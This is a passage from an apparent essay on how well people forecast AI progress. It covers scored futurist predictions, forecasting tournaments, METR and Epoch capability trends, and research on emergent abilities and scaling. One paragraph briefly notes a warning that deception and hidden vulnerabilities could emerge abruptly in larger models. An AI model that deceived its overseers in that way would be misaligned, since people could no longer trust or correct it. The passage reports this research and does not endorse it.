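| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | System exists, with credit for partial success | 76% on average |

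The scoring rules explain part of the spread. Mullins also checked 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, and 12 (37.5%) passed, compared with about 45% under Albright's rule. Predicting that something will exist by a certain year is much easier than predicting the year it will appear.

All four studies start from predictions that somebody made, so an important technology that nobody predicted does not lower anyone's score. Kott and Perconti called this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may suffer a catastrophic surprise. It is also a serious gap in a test of premise 1, which is about what people failed to predict.

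### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics had replied that nobody is any good at predicting the distant future. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he therefore asked a firm called Arb Research to score nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

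Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's came true, excluding ambiguous cases. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on the screens of their phones. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two in the air. Asimov and Clarke did about as well on the predictions that Arb rated difficult as on the rest, but Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky concluded that the record was mediocre but not hopeless. He noted that these were casual guesses and that people who forecast AI today put in far more work.

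The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Most of the others had made predictions too vague, too few or too distant to score. For comparison, he added some better forecasters from memory, which he admitted could bias the result. The software engineer Steve Yegge was right half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly because he took the cautious side of bets that other people had made badly.

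The assessments disagree partly because they cover different people, but the choice of predictions and the strictness of the scoring also matter. Kurzweil's predictions are often said to be 86% accurate. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions behind that claim and got 7%. Two other assessments, which Karnofsky cites, found that Kurzweil was right about as often as wrong over ten years, and wrong almost three times as often as right over twenty.

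Caplan's perfect score shows why a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were and how confident the forecaster was. One common remedy is the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose 45 out of 100 predicted events happen. A forecaster who gave each one 90% scores 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. One who gave each 45% scores about 0.25. Both made the same predictions and had the same hit rate, but the second knew how often to expect to be wrong. Karnofsky separates these two abilities. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but denies that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

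That seems a fair reading of Asimov and Clarke, though Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than either set of percentages. The forecasters who did badly tended to apply one big idea to every subject, while the better ones knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was to extend exponential curves. Around 2000 he expected computer performance to improve at an ever faster rate. He could have avoided this error, because according to Luu, chip engineers already knew that the recent spurt could not last, and even undergraduate courses covered the reasons.

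A poor record for futurists would support the argument for caution by making it more likely that something important about AI has gone unforeseen, but it would also weaken any confident forecast of a particular disaster.

### Machines and their consequences

Most of this evidence is about what machines can do, while premise 1 is mainly about how they affect people. Arb separated predictions about technical capabilities from those about how technology would interact with the economy or with culture. Across the three writers, 110 of the 216 predictions about capabilities came true (51%), compared with 61 of the 173 about economic or cultural interactions (35%). All three writers did worse on the latter.

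*Futurism's Track Record* reaches a similar conclusion, though it rests on one author's impression from much reading, not on a count. It describes futurists as fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. By contrast, it says respectable opinion in each period almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible.

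Mullins's figures fit this only in part. Economic forecasts were the least successful at 18%, compared with 37% for technology, but population forecasts did best at 41%. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. Kott and Perconti also mention a study of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, 13 of which had proved right thirty years later. Some social changes are therefore easier to predict than others, and the hard part seems to be predicting the effects of a particular invention.

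### Forecasts of AI abilities

Steinhardt, who had offered to bet on further abrupt changes in AI, organised one of the first careful tests of how well people can forecast it. In August 2021 he paid a forecasting company to run a contest with cash prizes. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best results that any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

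Steinhardt (2022) published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*. On MATH, a set of difficult competition problems for school students, the best system in 2021 solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% a year later, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On a broad exam-style benchmark, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were close on recognising actions in videos, where they expected 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. They were too optimistic about recognising images subtly altered to fool the system, where they expected 70.4% and the best system reached 66.1%.

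Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the mathematics benchmark, but progress was slower than they expected on the one benchmark that tested reliability under attack. Four benchmarks are too few to generalise from, and a developer could raise the result on one of them by releasing a single model just before the deadline.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. The participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on various global risks. One question asked whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal.

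One unlikely event proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the institute reported in 2025 that, across four AI questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the AI experts about 25%. Both groups had expected slower progress, though the experts were less surprised.

Forecasters may still be making the same mistake. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, gives a much longer-range forecast, which nobody will be able to score for years. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median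 expert expected it in 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Forecasters who expected more

People who expected very rapid progress have made the opposite error. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure it later revised to "more like 75%". At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months.

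So the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, though not by much for a forecast that many readers had considered extreme. It is also unusual in being specific enough to grade. The somewhat slower progress in 2025 doesn't settle whether the later predictions are right, because most of the dramatic developments depend on AI systems speeding up AI research, and an early delay could shrink or grow.

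Some crowd forecasts have also moved later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The date moved back by roughly as much time as had passed, so the expected wait hardly changed. For several years before that, the median had moved much closer. Like the expert panel's 2050, this date depends heavily on how the question defines general AI, so the two can't be treated as forecasts of the same event.

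Much older forecasts show the same error on a larger scale. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

### Measuring the overall trend

Ideally, forecasters would predict one general measure of ability instead of scores on separate tests. Two such measures have become popular, and both use the same type of curve as the Elo formula for chess.

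METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time. It collects tasks, most of them in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do each one. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, roughly

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *P* the model's chance of success and *β* a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need much less time.

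In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about seven hours for March 2026. That month, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours.

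METR can't say how far above 16 hours the time horizon is. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours may fit the results almost equally well. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because METR also needs to know how long people take to do them. Forecasters who used this measure therefore have no reliable result to score their forecasts against when the horizon is above 16 hours.

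The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates an ability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark, so that a model's score is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When models have mastered the easy benchmarks, the harder ones still distinguish between them. Epoch can add new ones without starting again, as long as some models have taken both old and new tests.

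On this index, the best model's score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 with GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates the recent rate of increase at 14 to 15 points a year. Projecting from GPT-5's score at that rate gives about 165 or 166 for September 2026, one or two points below the actual score.

That is a good result for trend forecasting, but it depends on when the forecaster starts. Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier rate from March 2023 would have given only about 153 for September 2026. Nobody made that forecast, since Epoch created the index later, but it illustrates Popper's point that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do.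 In 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning to train models, which may be one cause of the faster growth.

### Has AI always surprised the experts?

Scored forecasts show that AI has not always progressed faster than experts expected, although people often claim it has. The errors differ depending on what people were trying to predict.

| Target | Progress faster than forecast | Progress slower than forecast | Close |
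|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trend | METR's time horizon in early 2026, compared with a seven-month doubling | *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 | Epoch's index since 2024 |
| Particular ability | Competition mathematics and exam questions in 2022; Olympiad gold in 2025 | Resistance to altered images in 2022; a chess champion by 1968 | Recognising actions in videos in 2022 |
| Effect on society | Few scored forecasts | Replacement of radiologists | Few scored forecasts |

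Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on recent tests of language and mathematics, and some underestimated it badly. This pattern is strong enough that a forecaster should correct for it. But it doesn't hold for all of AI's history or for every ability, and the people who expected the fastest progress have overestimated it.

Effects on society may lag further behind. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in many countries can't find enough. Hinton was closer to right about reading scans than about the profession. Radiologists do other work too, and hospitals, insurers and regulators all affect how soon a new tool replaces anyone. However, one famous forecast can't show how accurate such forecasts usually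 are, especially since people tend to remember the ones that later look foolish.

The surprises in these contests were also about timing. The forecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance had described the outcome exactly but expected it later. A government could guard against such an error simply by preparing earlier than the median forecast suggests.

Scored contests provide much less evidence about how well people foresee unlisted possibilities, because organisers can only ask about events that someone has already thought of. Steinhardt's contest gave no points for noticing a fifth ability that mattered more than the four he chose. Even a forecaster with a perfect record on such questions might not know which important question is missing.

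Organisers could test this indirectly by publishing a list of the known kinds of harm from AI and asking forecasters for the probability that a serious harm outside the list will occur within three years. Independent judges would then decide whether one had occurred. As with the chatbot's failures, the answer would depend on how broadly the organisers drew the categories, so they would have to fix these in advance. After several rounds, anyone could compare the forecasts with how often such harms had occurred.

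## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Particular abilities may be harder to forecast than overall trends because some appear suddenly. Steinhardt based his case for qualitative change partly on such jumps, and Ganguli and colleagues documented several. Researchers have since argued about whether the jumps are real or come from how people score the tests. More recently, they have begun to look inside models when an ability appears.

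### Jumps as models grow

The best-known collection of these jumps is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In its examples, results stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it past some threshold. This definition is narrower than Steinhardt's use of the word, which also covered gradual changes.

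One example is Word in Context, a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later trained PaLM, which kept the one-directional design but had 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance. The developers' guess was reasonable, but a larger model succeeded without the change in design.

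Some techniques also work only in large models. Asking models to write out their reasoning step by step improved their answers only once they had around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only in much larger ones.

These thresholds can change, however. Another team soon got similar instruction-following from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two older models, with 137 billion and 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. A rule that exempts models below a certain size from safety tests could therefore miss abilities that used to require a larger model.

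Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This rules out only one method of prediction. If every small model scores at chance, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, but some other measurement of the same models might still help them predict the ability.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^10.

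| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.99, the model goes from two mistakes per answer to almost none. If only perfect answers count, its score rises from 11% to 90%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that has learned nothing.

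The same reasoning shows how the smooth fall in loss described by scaling laws can produce a jump in correct answers. The chance of getting a token right is roughly e^(−loss), so the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is roughly e^(−10 × loss). If the loss per token on such answers falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, the share of perfect answers rises from about 2% to 14% and then to 37%.

Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. If a model that misses one token tends to miss others too, the share of perfect answers will be higher than *p*^10 and the jump will be less sharp.

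"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them, the jump became a steady improvement as model size increased. When only perfect answers counted but the test had many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

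They also examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 scoring rules, and two of these, exact match and a multiple-choice rule, accounted for over 92% of them. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation for the jumps and found it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't need to produce a long perfect answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a sharp cutoff of its own. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26%, and that lifts it above the other three, the score for the question goes from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the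 Brier score, which depends on the probability itself, the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. Networks that compress and rebuild images improve smoothly as they grow. But if a researcher counts an image as rebuilt only when the error falls below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

These tests show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but they don't show that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper claims only that some of the reported abilities seem to be mirages. It also notes that several of the models with reported jumps, including Gopher and PaLM, were not open to outside testing. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists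 did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

A jump can still matter even if a smoother score shows gradual improvement. Someone who wants a working program, whether for ordinary use or to break into a bank, may need every token to be right, because one wrong character can stop it running. For that person, a model with *p* = 0.8 is nearly useless and one with *p* = 0.99 is very useful.

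But a change that is abrupt for the user may still be predictable. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, someone who measures it in small models can calculate at what size perfect answers will become common. Wei and colleagues had found a similar signal on six tasks with jumps, where the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that still scored near chance. They could not use it to predict the size at which scores would rise, though researchers have since tried to make forecasts from such signals. It is therefore unclear whether these jumps were impossible to predict, even though nobody foresaw them.

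### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps seem to appear even with smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They found that two models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, even if one was smaller and had trained on more text. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules.

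Du and colleagues' finding would help forecasters because scaling laws predict the loss well. A developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears can estimate how much compute a new model needs to reach it. However, the developer can only learn this threshold from models that have already crossed it. If every model so far scores at chance, the developer can't tell whether the threshold is close or far away. Du and colleagues also compared models with the same training data and design, so a threshold measured for one company's models may be wrong for another's.

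### Grokking

An ability can also appear suddenly within a single training run, as in grokking, one of Steinhardt's four examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple calculations and kept back part of each table for testing. In one case, a network was almost perfect on the training entries after about 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the held-back entries. Anyone who tested it after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it could only memorise. Networks with less training data took longer to do well on the held-back entries.

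Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offered an explanation based on the overall size of a network's parameters. A network that starts with large parameters quickly memorises its training examples, but it does well on new examples only when its parameters are neither too small nor too large. If the training method also shrinks the parameters a little at each step, they slowly reach the right range, and the network's test results then improve sharply.

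Within a year of Power and colleagues' paper, Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and to eliminate it on tables of calculations. Once researchers had an idea of the cause, they could control, at least in small networks, an abrupt change that had surprised its discoverers.

### One recipe, different results

Most graphs of ability against size show only one model at each size, because training is expensive. But each training run starts from random parameter values and takes its examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied what happens when only the seed changes.

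Researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few models in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually.

A gradual change in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the third. The chance rises by 15 percentage points each time, but the most common result switches from failure to success at the third size. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability needs the largest size. Another company using the same data might succeed with its smallest model.

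Learning to add longer numbers also required a minimum number of layers. Models with only one layer never learned to do it, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had enough layers, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were much larger. A model can therefore have an ability that the typical model of its size lacks.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously. The two groups remained, so the exact-match rule did not cause the split.

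Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced part of the final layers with random values. They then retrained 80 copies of each on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark with four options per question. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, copies of the smaller model split into two groups, while copies of the larger one all scored around the 25% expected from guessing, or better. The lower group scored close to 0% because its copies didn't produce answers in the required form. The split therefore mainly reflected whether a copy had learned the test's format, which is less impressive than learning the subject matter.

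Their third experiment was about grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the models' training data fitted both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the cruder rule. A developer who trained one six-layer model would probably see a perfect score and have no reason to suspect that another run could score 0%.

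This partly conflicts with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform equally well. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the overall training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results split into two groups. Perhaps loss predicts abilities reliably far from a threshold and poorly near it, but neither study tests this.

With 200 runs, researchers can measure the chance of success, which makes the outcome a risk in Knight's sense. A company that can afford only one run of its largest model can't measure that chance.

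### Catching an ability as it appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. Their explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in a text.

Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", so the model has to use that earlier word more than the others. It does this with attention heads, components that work side by side in each layer. At each position in the text, a head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then passes on a mixture of information about those tokens:

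output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *w*₁ is the weight on the first token, *v*₁ the information about that token, and so on. The set of weights is the head's attention pattern. Early in training the weights are often spread almost evenly, so the output is a blur of everything in the text. After more training, a head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, for example, or on one particular name.

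Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds at each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps.

They tested four simple abilities: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and giving the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used one prompt for each ability and counted it as present once the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

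All ten runs learned to copy at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned at widely different points in training, although larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

That probability is a continuous measure of a single token, so neither the *p*^10 effect nor a multiple-choice cutoff can explain the jump. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so a jump between two consecutive checkpoints takes less than 1% of training. The change could still be gradual within those 1,000 steps.

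The jumps coincided with new attention patterns. In the example with the two names, one head put a lot of weight on "John" before the ability appeared, and moved most of it to "Mary" afterwards. But two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so Baherwani and colleagues ran a further experiment:

1. They took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it.
2. They gave the later model the prompt and recorded its attention patterns.
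3. They gave the earlier model the same prompt but made some of its heads use the recorded patterns, leaving its parameters and the rest of its calculations alone.

Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later model into the earlier one recovered most of the later model's performance. So the earlier model could already do the rest of the task but lacked these patterns. Abilities usually depended on more than one head. To copy numbers, for instance, a model needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the token to copy.

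This is stronger evidence than a graph of scores, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the case for calling an ability emergent is strongest when researchers can find an internal mechanism that explains it, whatever the shape of the graph. They note that nobody has yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

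The experiment doesn't provide an early warning, however, because Baherwani and colleagues needed the later model to know which patterns to copy. They also chose the 16 heads with the largest effects on the same prompt, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on a new prompt.

Even for an ability as simple as copying, different prompts began to work at different times in the same training run. An average over many prompts would therefore tend to rise more gradually than the result on any one of them. In the largest models, the sets of influential heads for different prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so the prompts relied on partly shared mechanisms.

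### Why the right pattern is hard to find

To find out why attention patterns appear abruptly, Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, the model receives 16 random digits, each 0 or 1, and must produce 16 more. Each new digit is 1 if the sum of three particular input digits is odd, and 0 if it is even. The model must learn from examples which three digits to use.

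The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, as the model learned the rule for one output digit after another. Partial progress doesn't show in such a task. A model that uses only two of the three digits can do no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

The number of possible digit combinations also matters. There are 560 ways to choose three digits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight, which fits the finding that rules involving about half the digits were the hardest to learn. With 32 input digits, the models learned almost no rules beyond the simplest within 10,000 training steps.

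A second task used cellular automata, in which each new cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The correct pattern was simple, but as the rows grew, the models had to find it in a longer text. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct cells, the models began to learn almost immediately.

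Adding attention heads sped up learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads give a better chance of finding the right pattern. This may explain why larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier, and why the timing still depends on luck.

A model's design matters as well as its size. MLP-Mixer, a design that doesn't use attention, learned the task with the odd and even totals about ten times as fast as the standard design, although it did worse on the cellular automata. If something similar holds for useful abilities, a new design could make an ability appear sooner without any increase in compute, and a forecaster who tracked only compute would miss it.

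### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for how a model's overall loss could fall smoothly even if the model learns in jumps. In their account, a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

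In a simplified version, predicting each token takes exactly one skill. The loss on a token is 0 if the model has the skill and 1 if it doesn't. The share of tokens that require the *k*th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k*². The most common skill accounts for 61% of tokens, the second for 15%, the third for 7% and the fourth for 4%. The average loss is the share of tokens whose skills the model still lacks.

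| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.019 |

Doubling the number of skills a model learns roughly halves its loss. If larger models have room for proportionally more skills, the loss follows a smooth scaling law even though the models learn each skill suddenly.

The example also illustrates Ganguli and colleagues' point that any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. Skill number 100 covers only about 0.006% of tokens, so learning it lowers the average loss by just 0.00006, too little to notice on a graph. A model could therefore learn a skill that is important but rarely needed in text, such as recognising a certain type of security flaw, without any visible change in the loss.

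Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on artificial data. They also used an automatic method to sort the behaviour of real language models into skills. They found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the type of curve the theory requires, but called this finding tentative. Baherwani and colleagues found that models do abruptly learn one of these skills, continuing numbered lists.

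Some later work disputes the details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls as training continues. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the idea of separate skills but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and at the same time, rather than one after another. If so, a single skill might show some progress before it becomes useful, and someone who knew how to measure that progress would have more warning.

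The quantization model also distinguishes abrupt change from unpredictable change, which the argument for caution often treats as the same. In the simplified version, a language model acquires every skill abruptly, but someone who knew how often text requires each skill could predict the order in which they appear. Abrupt change is hard to predict mainly because nobody knows these frequencies for real text, and because chance affects the timing.

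### From simple tasks to dangerous abilities

The experiments with many seeds used models far smaller than the ones that worry people. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, is more than 400 times as large as the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. They call it an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Their experiments also cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and abilities may appear differently during reinforcement learning.

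Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities. They mentioned hidden vulnerabilities, unintended deception and harmful content as possibilities, but did not show that any of these appears at a threshold. Their closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that researchers had chosen because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods. On a multiple-choice version, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the largest scored over 20 percentage points above it. This improvement would have surprised anyone who expected larger models to keep getting worse, as the GPT-3 models had.

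Whether complicated abilities appear more abruptly than simple ones may depend on how the skills involved combine. Breaking into a computer network, for example, probably takes many skills. If each skill helps a little on its own, success should increase gradually as a model acquires them, but if the task requires all of them, a model may fail completely until it has the last one. If a task requires five skills and each is present in 80% of training runs, independently of the others, only about 33% of runs will produce a model that can do the whole task. If each skill is present in 95% of runs, about 77% will.

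In the second case, testers could measure each skill separately and give credit for partial success, instead of waiting for a model to complete the whole attack. A model that has four of the five skills would then score much higher than one that has none. This only works if testers know which skills the attack requires, and a model might find a method that uses other skills.

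## Attempts to predict a large model's abilities from small ones

A leading AI company now spends roughly $500 million on computing for a single large training run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Before spending that much, the company wants to know what the model will be able to do. The cheapest way to find out is to train small models in the same way, test them and extend the trend. Researchers can do this fairly reliably for the loss, but they still disagree about how well it works for particular abilities.

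### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Researchers first fit a scaling law to the losses of small models and use it to predict the large model's loss. They then fit a second curve, which relates loss to the score on a downstream task (a test of a particular ability, such as arithmetic), and use it to turn the predicted loss into a predicted score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the second curve:

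*y* = *a* · exp(*cx*) + *b*.

Here *y* is the score and *x* is a measure, usually the loss, of how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. Researchers choose the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the small models' results. When *a* is negative and *c* is positive, the score rises as the loss falls, and *b* is the score's upper limit.

Suppose *a* = −0.05, *b* = 0.95 and *c* = 1. A model with a loss of 2.5 then scores 34%, and one with a loss of 2.2 scores 50%. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.0 for the large model, the second curve predicts a score of 58%. But if the second curve is perfect and the loss turns out to be 1.9, the model will score 62%. An error in the first step therefore carries over into the second.

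### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction of this kind for GPT-4. It predicted the score directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, which used as little as a thousandth of the compute, and extrapolated it to GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

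OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in ten to success every time. This makes progress visible while the pass rate itself is still close to zero. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so in its report on GPT-4, OpenAI limited the prediction to problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

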